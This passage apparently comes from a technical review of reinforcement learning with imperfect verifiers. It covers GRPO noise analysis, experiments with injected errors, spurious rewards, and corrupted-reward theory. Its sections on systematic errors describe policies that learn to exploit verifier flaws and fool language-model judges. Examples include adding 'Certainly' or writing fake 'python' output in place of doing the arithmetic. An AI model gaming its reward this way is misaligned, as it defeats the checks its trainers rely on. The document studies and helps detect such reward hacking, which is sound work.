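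With small groups, false positives also cause a problem on very hard prompts. If all eight responses are wrong and ρ+ is 0.1, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65. The resulting updates cancel on average, but until they do, they move the policy at random. False negatives can't occur on prompts the policy never solves, since there are no correct answers to reject, but they have the same effect on prompts it always solves, where a ρ− of 0.1 means that 57% of groups contain a wrongly rejected answer.

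Under Dr. GRPO, both verifiers shrink the average update to 30% of its error-free size, but the kind of error still affects how noisy the updates are. J/σ̃ measures the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect responses, relative to the spread of the rewards. False positives lower this ratio more than false negatives do on hard prompts, so a verifier with many false positives still needs more samples for equally reliable updates.

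### When the endpoint falls

The "rate, not fate" result assumes training without a KL penalty. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, any penalty moves the endpoint from perfect accuracy (x = 0) to somewhere between that and the starting accuracy. Random errors move it closer to the starting accuracy because they weaken the reward signal but not the penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues derive the endpoint for GRPO. They assume that each round of training finds the best policy for the current objective, including the penalty. If p is the accuracy on a prompt before a round, the accuracy after it is

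p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−J/(β·σ̃))),

where p₀ is the starting model's accuracy and β is the penalty coefficient. The standard deviation is σ̃ = √(F(1 − F)), where F = ρ+ + J·p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. (The full formula adds a tiny constant under the root.) Training has reached its endpoint when p′ equals p.

When p₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, a perfect verifier (J = 1, F = p) gives accuracies of 0.753, 0.717 and 0.697 over successive rounds, settling at 0.681. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the accuracies are 0.563, 0.503 and 0.505, and they stay at 0.505. More training rounds do not close this gap of about 18 points. The gap also depends on the starting point. From p₀ = 0.5, accuracy rises almost to 1 with the perfect verifier but only to 0.82 with the imperfect one.

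A smaller penalty raises the endpoint. In the example with p₀ = 0.2, lowering β from 1 to 0.66 brings the imperfect verifier's endpoint back up to 0.681, and at β = 0.1 it is above 0.9999. Many trainers use coefficients of 0.01 or drop the penalty altogether, and in those cases the formula predicts that errors barely lower the endpoint. If such a run ends with lower accuracy, too few training steps are a more likely cause than the penalty.

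El Mansouri and colleagues also measured how much accuracy falls when errors are left uncorrected. They flipped verdicts at random while training five small models with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty, and final accuracy was 0.2 to 30.7 points lower than without errors. The drop depended as much on the model as on the error rates. At ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.4, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points on competition maths, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. Part of the drop may come from the training setup, which left out the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring this limit in a short test raised the uncorrected run's accuracy by about 6 points.

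### How much noise models have tolerated

Some experiments found much smaller losses. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, using four responses per problem and no KL penalty. For each problem, they reversed the rewards of all the responses together with a set probability. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of problems, J was only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without errors. When they reversed the rewards for 50%, J was zero and training collapsed.

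Lv and colleagues suggest that the policy tolerates wrong rewards because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. As evidence, they trained the model with a reward based on the number of phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses became so long that the length limit cut them off before the final answer.

The result at 40% doesn't require that explanation, since a positive J is enough for the average update to favour correct answers. The reward in the phrase experiment carries no information about correctness. If it still takes this model to 70%, most of the improvement on MATH-500 needs very little information. That makes the benchmark a poor place to measure how much errors harm learning, because accuracy could stay high even if the policy had learned much less from the verifier's verdicts.

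The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of problems had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, J = 0.4 should only slow learning, but the equation describes the average path of training. Individual updates vary around that average, and a weak policy may drift until it produces too few correct answers to recover.

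Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a more careful test on code. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP, with three unit tests per task, groups of 16 and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of tests the program passed. They added noise by reversing all of a group's test results with a set probability. They ran three to six seeds per noise level and evaluated the policy with the correct tests on 90 held-out problems.

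Without errors, the average score over two fixed evaluations late in training was 0.890. The policy scored within 1 percentage point of this at noise levels up to 20%, and fell short by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The interval covers variation between training runs but not the choice of problems, and a single validation problem accounts for 1.1 points. The losses are clear at higher noise levels, with peak scores 8.3 points lower at 40% and 30.1 points lower at 50%.

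Even at 50% noise, the policy improved from 0.487 to a peak of about 0.6. The test results carried no information at that level, but the experimenters left intact a 0.25 penalty for responses without a code block. Some of the improvement at every noise level may therefore come from better formatting.

How the errors fall within a group turned out to matter. These are peak scores at 10% noise, with the number of seeds in brackets:

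| Pattern of errors | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All results for the whole group reversed | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| All results for single responses reversed | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| Single test results reversed | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability 0.1, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the error-free one, whatever the difficulty of the prompt. Reversing the verdicts on single responses also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. On a prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time, the formula for α then gives an average update about 50% of its error-free size. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal and the policy unchanged, whereas reversing single verdicts with probability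 0.1 produces at least one wrong verdict, and hence a meaningless update, in 81% of such groups.

Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They reversed whole problems because they thought that reversing single responses would slow training but hardly affect the final result. The comparison by Plesner and colleagues used too few seeds to estimate the size of the difference precisely, but the difference was in the same direction for both of their models. Whole-group reversal is also an unusual kind of error, because few real checkers reject all the correct answers to a prompt while accepting all the wrong ones. Tolerance of 20% or 30% whole-group noise is therefore weak evidence about how training would go with a verifier that misjudges individual responses at the same rate.

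Plesner and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, with one seed each. They warn that these runs can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group of responses, their program randomly chose whether to turn all passes into failures and whether to turn all failures into passes. If it made only one of these changes, every response received the same reward and the group contributed nothing to training. If it made both, every advantage changed sign.

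With a false negative rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.05, for example, a group's advantages stay correct 66.5% of the time, are reversed 1.5% of the time and are lost 32% of the time. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, although the formatting penalty complicates this slightly. Differences between the swapped settings are therefore mostly due to chance.

Real judges did not behave like random noise. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted test results instead of running the tests, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the policy reached 0.871. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates.

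### Whether more rollouts close the gap

If errors only slow learning, more computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) by training two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. They varied the false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 0.5 and sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt, which made 108 combinations for each model. They ran each combination with one seed, one pass through the data and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

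Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that more rollouts helped at all noise levels but did not remove the gap between accurate and inaccurate verifiers. In the equations they fitted to their results, each doubling of the group size adds 3.4 points of final accuracy for the larger model and 6.2 for the smaller one. They conclude that computation can't replace a better verifier.

Their additional runs with equal error rates qualify this. With 64 responses per prompt and 30% of verdicts wrong, the 1.5B model beat an error-free run with 4 responses per prompt. The 0.5B model did so with 40% of verdicts wrong. Sampling sixteen times as many responses can thus outweigh substantial noise, at least compared with an error-free run that uses so few responses.

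The experiment also tests "rate, not fate" only indirectly. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a larger group makes each update less erratic but does not change the average speed, which depends on the number of steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues held the number of steps nearly fixed. They stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off by then, but they also found that runs with high error rates took considerably longer to reach their final accuracy. A run with more steps and fresh problems would test the claim better.

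The study's abstract says that false negatives degrade performance faster than false positives, but the fitted equations barely support this. For each model, the table gives the change in final accuracy that the equation predicts when only one kind of error occurs:

| Errors | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives | −6.1 points | +8.5 points |
| 30% false negatives | −2.1 points | +7.8 points |
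| 50% false positives | −14.1 points | +4.9 points |
| 50% false negatives | −9.7 points | +2.6 points |

False positives harm the 0.5B model more than false negatives do, while the two kinds of error are almost equally harmful to the 1.5B model. The advantage gap roughly predicts this, since the smaller model solves fewer problems and false positives should therefore harm it more. With only one seed per setting, though, the agreement could be chance.

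The predicted gains for the 1.5B model should also be treated with caution. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a moderate rate of false positives may regularise training, and they warn against reading much into the exact optimum. A simpler explanation is that the gains could come from the shape of the equation. If accuracy stays flat at low error rates and drops steeply when both rates are high, a quadratic fitted to it will tend to bulge upward in between, even if errors never help.

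### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores the response has J = 0, so the policy should learn nothing from it. Yet Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), found large gains from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gupta and Joshi give the gains on MATH-500 as 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. By contrast, accuracy at J = 0 barely moved in Rad and colleagues' code experiment and collapsed in Lv and colleagues' maths experiment.

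One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues, who found signs of such contamination in Qwen2.5 and wrote a generator of new arithmetic problems to avoid it. On the new problems, correct rewards produced lasting gains, while random and incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation. Training on spurious rewards dramatically changed accuracy on MATH-500 and another familiar benchmark, but produced only a marginal gain on a benchmark free of leaked problems. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern of memorisation, but Llama and OLMo models did not.

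Memorisation may not explain all of the improvement. On the benchmark without leaks, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes this to abilities the model already had, such as laying out a solution in a standard form, which almost any training can bring out. The phrase reward that took Qwen-2.5-7B to 70% also fits this explanation.

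Another explanation is *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit restricts rare tokens more tightly than common ones. Overall, this could make the model more likely to write what it already tends to write, which would raise accuracy if its most likely answer is usually right. Rad and colleagues' equation omits clipping because its effect vanishes when the update steps are small.

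*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts, arguing that the clipping bias provides no useful learning signal and mainly controls the policy's entropy, and that contamination can't explain the gains. The disagreement is unresolved, but the results on new arithmetic problems are hard to reconcile with the idea that random rewards teach general mathematical skill.

Some of the gain from training with a noisy verifier would have happened anyway, and a trainer can measure that part by running the same training with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a perfect verifier produces a gain of 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards. If errors eliminated half of that difference, the total gain would still be about 25 points, and the verifier would look much more robust than it is.

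## Errors that depend on what the model writes

Random errors mostly slow training when J is positive. Systematic errors can do more damage, because the policy can learn to trigger them and two error rates don't describe what the verifier rewards.

### The bias that two rates can't remove

For a prompt x and a response y, write the verifier's average reward as

E[r̃ | x, y] = r∗(x, y) + b(x, y).

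If y is incorrect, the bias b is the probability that the verifier accepts it. If y is correct, b is minus the probability that the verifier rejects it. A deterministic verifier has a bias of 1, −1 or 0 on each response.

The average policy-gradient update is the gradient of the average reward, so it splits into two parts:

average update = ∇E[r∗] + ∇E[b].

The first part makes correct responses more likely. The second favours responses with a higher bias than other responses to the same prompt, whether or not they are correct. A bias that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes it.

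With random errors, b has only two values, ρ+ for incorrect responses and −ρ− for correct ones. The second part of the update is then −(1 − J) times the first, and the total is J times the error-free update. Other errors leave a remainder. Let ρ+ and ρ− be averages over the responses that the policy currently writes to the prompt, and let d(x, y) be the difference between the average reward for y and the average for all responses that are equally correct. Then

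E[r̃ | x, y] = ρ+ + J·r∗(x, y) + d(x, y).

Backward correction subtracts ρ+ and divides by J, which leaves r∗ + d/J. This restores the true reward's scale but enlarges d by a factor of 1/J.

Suppose a judge accepts every correct response and every response that contains a certain phrase. Of 100 responses, 20 are correct, 8 are incorrect and contain the phrase, and 72 are incorrect and don't contain it. Then ρ+ is 0.1, ρ− is 0, and J is 0.9, so the judge looks excellent. The surrogate reward is 1 for an acceptance and −0.11 for a rejection. It averages 0 over incorrect responses, as it should, but incorrect responses with the phrase get 1, the same as correct ones.

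If training raises the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 20/28 (71%) of the policy's responses end up correct, and the other 29% are wrong and contain the phrase. The judge now accepts every response, so ρ+ is 1, J is 0, every advantage is zero, and learning stops.

Measuring the rates again during training makes this worse. Once ρ+ reaches 0.9, J is 0.1 and the surrogate for a rejected response is −9. Dr. GRPO then pushes the model toward the phrase ten times as strongly as it would with the raw reward. Forward correction has the same flaw, because it also gives all accepted responses one multiplier and all rejected responses another.

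A trainer who knew the phrase could estimate separate error rates for responses that contain it. But the judge accepts right and wrong answers alike among those responses, so J is zero and the trainer could not use the verdicts to tell which responses deserve the reward. The trainer could still withhold the reward from all of them.

### What is learnable when the errors are unknown

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied the general problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

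They prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

1. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 minus its original value.
2. The mirror world's corruption function cancels this change, so the learner observes the same rewards in both worlds.
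3. The learner therefore behaves identically in both, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t.
4. Whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other, so it must do badly in at least one of them.

Learning requires some restriction on the errors. Everitt and colleagues first assume that certain states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt, but these assumptions are not enough. They construct cases with n risky states in which a learner can lose 1 − 1/n of the reward at every step, even if it can move freely and most states have high true rewards. A learner that reasons about which rewards are probably false and tries to maximise the true reward can lose just as much. It learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it never gets evidence against an inflated reward.

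The problem becomes solvable if the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that a learner can find the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q observations can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

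Here, a response to a prompt corresponds to a state. The verifier judges a misleading response through the same feature that misleads it, as with the reading from the shower. A trusted checker that looks at the same response corresponds to a safe state. A vote among several judges works only if few of them can be wrong about the same response, but Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that judges share many of their mistakes.

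For learners without such feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less aggressively. A *quantilising* learner picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 in true reward per step. The guarantee assumes that many states have high true rewards, which does not hold for a policy that rarely solves its prompts.

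Wang and colleagues note that their results don't contradict the theorem, because they assume a random process generates the noise. That assumption alone would not be enough. With two reward levels, the mirror world has the rows of the confusion matrix swapped, which changes J to −J, and a learner that knew neither matrix could not tell the two worlds apart. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the learner knows the matrix, or can estimate it because most observations are right. They also require the matrix to be invertible. The shower's matrix is not invertible, because the shower turns every true reward into 1, which makes the rows identical.

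### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier to see how different kinds affect training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. They chose the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

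Some of the planted errors were random. Others made the verifier reject correct answers in a certain format, accept answers that were close to the right one, or accept any response containing a particular word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training, with one attempt per problem.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
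| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Random, ρ+ = 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random, ρ− = 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects responses with displayed LaTeX formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
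| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, the oracle reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends up at a similar level, although OLMo3-7B had not reached that level after 500 steps with random false negatives. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stops well short of that level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, here almost to zero.

The plateaus follow the same pattern as the judge with the phrase. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every response received the same reward, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. The smaller model kept much of its ability. After training with "Certainly", it solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after error-free training. The larger model lost more, solving 82.6% compared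 with 96.2% after error-free training.

The "Certainly" and "python" errors are of the same kind, but the first stalled training and the second destroyed the policy. The outcomes differed because of what the policy wrote around each word. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise normal solution. With "python", it learned to write something resembling a program, followed by an invented output, and stopped doing the arithmetic.

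The three outcomes recurred across three random seeds, with two other training methods (including Dr. GRPO), and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect. The same model collapsed under most of the tolerances for approximate answers, possibly because it could already produce nearly correct answers and gained nothing from being rewarded for them.

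### Conditional advantage

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t. Let A∗(y) be the advantage that response y would have under a perfect verifier, and let S_t be the set of responses that contain t. Then

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A∗(y), summed over the responses in S_t.

A pattern's conditional advantage is positive if responses with the pattern tend to be better than others to the same prompt, and negative if they tend to be worse. In a group of four with one correct response, the error-free GRPO advantages are +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. A phrase that appears in the correct response and one incorrect response has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in incorrect responses has one of −0.58.

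Egashira and colleagues tested the idea on three-word phrases. They collected 9,216 responses from the untrained OLMo3-7B and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained one policy for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted every response containing that phrase. Of the 51, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 a negative one. These four examples illustrate the pattern:

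| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" eventually repeated its instructions without giving an answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

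A phrase can die out even when the verifier accepts every response that contains it. One explanation comes from Rad and colleagues' model, in which the most common successful line of reasoning displaces the others. A wrong pattern that is always rewarded gets the same reward as a correct solution, so it displaces correct solutions only if it is common enough at the start. Once nearly all the other responses are correct, the phrase no longer gives a response any advantage.

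The examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two quantities. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify", −0.017 for "reason step by" and +0.033 for "to the result", which places the best result between the worst one and a plateau. The sign and the frequency have to be considered separately.

Conditional advantage can be used for forecasting only if someone already suspects the pattern and has a trusted checker to compute A∗. It is most useful for deciding which known flaws to fix first. A flaw whose trigger is already common in the untrained policy's wrong answers is more urgent than one whose trigger the policy never writes.

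### When fewer errors do more harm

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts approximate answers and kept only the half of its accepted range above the right answer, or only the half below. The new verifier accepts no wrong answers that the old one would have rejected, so its false positive rate was lower at the start of training. But training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B.

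Suppose the right answer is 100. A verifier with a symmetric tolerance of 10% accepts anything from 90 to 110, so the policy doesn't need to be precise. A policy that can't calculate exactly is still most likely to be accepted if it aims for the middle of the range, which is the right answer. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the middle is 105, so the policy is more likely to be accepted if it aims too high.

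False negatives did much less harm, even at extreme rates. One verifier rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English, so ρ− began near 1. Qwen3-1.7B-Base avoided rejection by switching to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B did so by inserting repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both models then learned arithmetic. A policy can avoid a false negative and still be correct, so avoiding it does little harm beyond the time it takes and, in this case, the loss of readable English. When the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of prompts, the policy cannot avoid the false negatives, because the rewards give it no information about those prompts.

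Triggers that worked only some of the time were also less harmful. When the verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word and trained almost normally. A correct answer always earned the reward in these runs, so it earned more reward on average than the trigger, whereas a fully reliable trigger earned as much as a correct answer. This suggests that a trainer could weaken an unknown trigger by having a trusted checker recheck a random half of all acceptances, though Egashira and colleagues did not test that.

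### Using a trusted checker on some steps

They did test a related remedy, in which a perfect verifier replaced the flawed one on some training steps. For errors that caused a plateau, using it on one step in ten was enough to make the plateau more like a delay. For "python", occasional use only slowed the collapse, and it took a perfect verifier on every second step to prevent it.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger, and the false positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to include the trigger in responses that were also correct. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so its steps produced no advantages, and the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. If a trainer used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, the policy would eventually learn nothing from the other nine. At that point, dropping the flawed verifier and training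 only on what the perfect verifier can check would give the same benefit in fewer steps.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen, but they don't measure how often real verifiers cause it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an experiment with flaws already present in an existing test suite. The researcher preregistered the design and the main criterion, fixing them before seeing the results. Two sets of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight, five seeds and no KL penalty. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other instead used about 105 extra tests per task.

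The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward, but this undeserved reward did not measurably harm the policy. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with extra tests, those runs finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The whole interval meets the preregistered criterion of a loss of less than 1.5 points.

The policy showed no sign of learning to exploit the tests. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. Two other small models, trained for 800 steps, showed no increase in this share either, although a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected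 in one of them.

In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to false positives. This did no visible damage, possibly because these errors differed from the planted ones in several ways.

**The flaws were specific to each task.** A word like "Certainly" earns the reward on every prompt, so each success reinforces a habit that works everywhere, whereas a program that wrongly passes one task's tests doesn't help with the next task. The study's counts of false positives imply about 800 groups per run, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times, which gave the policy little opportunity to memorise such programs.

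The wrong programs looked like honest attempts and passed some tests, and about half of them turned out not to be clearly wrong. Because they resembled correct programs, rewarding them probably reinforced much of what makes a program correct, as with a trigger whose conditional advantage is positive.

**Even the runs with the better tests gained only two to three points on held-out tasks**, whereas error-free training on the arithmetic task added 65 points or more. A loss of up to 1.5 points could therefore have been more than half of the gain. The confidence interval is narrower than that, but the experiment is still weak evidence of how leaky tests would affect a run in which the policy improves a great deal.

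The results are more useful for finding the flaws. Before training, the researcher drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would give undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that this check flagged, 45.9% of accepted programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

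Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the errors, because the errors were so concentrated. Some of those repairs would be to the extra tests, which occasionally rejected correct programs. Programs sampled during training revealed leaks in another 74 tasks that the first check had missed, so the check is worth repeating as training goes on.

Language-model judges make errors closer to those caused by the planted triggers. In maths experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), policies learned to fool judges that had been more accurate than the alternatives on a fixed set of labelled responses.

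### Errors shared within a group

Corrections that treat errors as random usually also treat them as independent, so that mistakes on different responses to a prompt tend to cancel. The correlation of 0.53 that Xin found between errors in the same group casts doubt on this, and it varied a great deal with the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Correlation of errors within a group |
|---|---|
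| Number with a unit written as text | 0.00 |
| Trailing spaces | 0.09 |
| Small whole or decimal number | 0.38 |
| Fraction | 0.47 |
| Other symbolic expression | 0.59 |
| Interval or tuple | 0.66 |
| Square root | 0.69 |

Errors caused by stray formatting were nearly independent from one response to the next, since one may include a unit while another leaves it out. Errors on answers with more structure tended to occur together. If the correct answer is an interval, most correct responses will contain an interval, and a matcher that can't compare intervals will misjudge all of those responses.

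Differences in difficulty between prompts may still explain part of the clustering. If a matcher errs on 5% of responses to some prompts and 60% of responses to others, its errors cluster by prompt even when they are independent within each prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-7B had a higher correlation, 0.66, but that run was incomplete and used a compressed version of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

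Xin did not train a policy, so we can only infer the effect on learning. Shared errors may do less harm than independent ones at the same rate. If four of eight responses are correct and the matcher rejects all four, every reward is zero and the group has no effect. If it rejects only one of the four, that correct response gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. Consistent with this, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the verdicts of whole groups reduced accuracy less than reversing those of single responses.

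They redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, however, and they note that this doesn't model errors a verifier makes consistently. A matcher that can't parse intervals will fail on the same prompts in every pass through the data, and the policy would learn nothing from those prompts, however long it trained. Counting errors separately for each form of answer would reveal this problem, which an average error rate would not.

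### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning is a training reward that keeps rising while the oracle reward stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi report that the two rewards diverged near step 450 in Huang and colleagues' run with a fine-tuned judge. They also report that the rewards diverged from about step 250 in a run on logic puzzles, where the checker tested only the predicted labels and not the rule that was supposed to produce them.

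A constant gap between the two rewards, like the one from the leaky MBPP tests, is less worrying than a growing one. To see whether a gap is growing, a trainer needs trusted verdicts on fresh responses at regular intervals. With 300 responses to different prompts, the oracle reward's margin of error is up to about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect a plateau like those on the arithmetic task.

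In Egashira and colleagues' runs with approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within the first tenth of training. Running these checks only at the start and end of such a run would reveal the problem only after all the computation had been used.

A rising false positive rate ρ+ is the second warning, but it can be harmless. The rate also rises if the policy learns to solve the prompts on which the verifier accepts few wrong answers, because its remaining wrong answers are then on prompts where the verifier accepts more of them. In that case the oracle reward rises too. If ρ+ rises but the oracle reward does not, the policy has probably found a trigger, and reading a few dozen of the newly accepted wrong answers will often show what they have in common.

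Another sign, which can be seen without a trusted checker, is that the verifier accepts every response in more and more groups as the policy approaches a plateau of this kind. The same thing happens when the policy has really mastered its prompts, so the trainer should recheck a few responses from those groups, starting with the prompts that the policy used to fail.

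## How the corrections have performed on language models

Corrected runs have scored higher than uncorrected ones, both when errors were injected at random and when they came from real matchers and reward models. When the errors came from wrong answer keys, the correction gave no reliable benefit. Where corrected runs did score higher, it is unclear why, because a correction that only rescales the update gives the policy no information about which verdicts were wrong.

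### Injected errors

El Mansouri and colleagues trained five models with Dr. GRPO while flipping an accurate checker's verdicts at known rates. They sampled five responses per prompt and used the AdamW optimiser, a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten passes through the data and one random seed. The table shows final accuracy (%) without and then with backward correction. The column headings give ρ+, and ρ− is always 0.1 higher.

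| Model and test set | No errors | ρ+ = 0.05 | ρ+ = 0.1 | ρ+ = 0.2 | ρ+ = 0.3 | ρ+ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 48.4 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.1 → 70.6 | 59.8 → 71.0 | 53.0 → 68.5 | 50.2 → 54.7 | 35.0 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | – | 39.7 → 43.3 | – | 34.2 → 39.1 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | – | 51.0 → 51.7 | – | 52.6 → 53.0 | – |
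| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | – | 39.5 → 45.2 | – | 24.9 → 31.6 | – |

The corrected run scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average, but it usually recovered only part of the loss. At the higher error rates, Qwen3-4B regained 6.7 of the 27.4 points it had lost.

Llama-3.2-1B is the odd case because its corrected run, at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, reached 71.0%, more than five points above the run with no reward errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the choice of test problems alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but a different random seed might.

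### Real reward models

They then replaced the checker with reward models and used error rates estimated on their calibration set. These are the results with Dr. GRPO:

| Task | Policy | Reward model | Estimated J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
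| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
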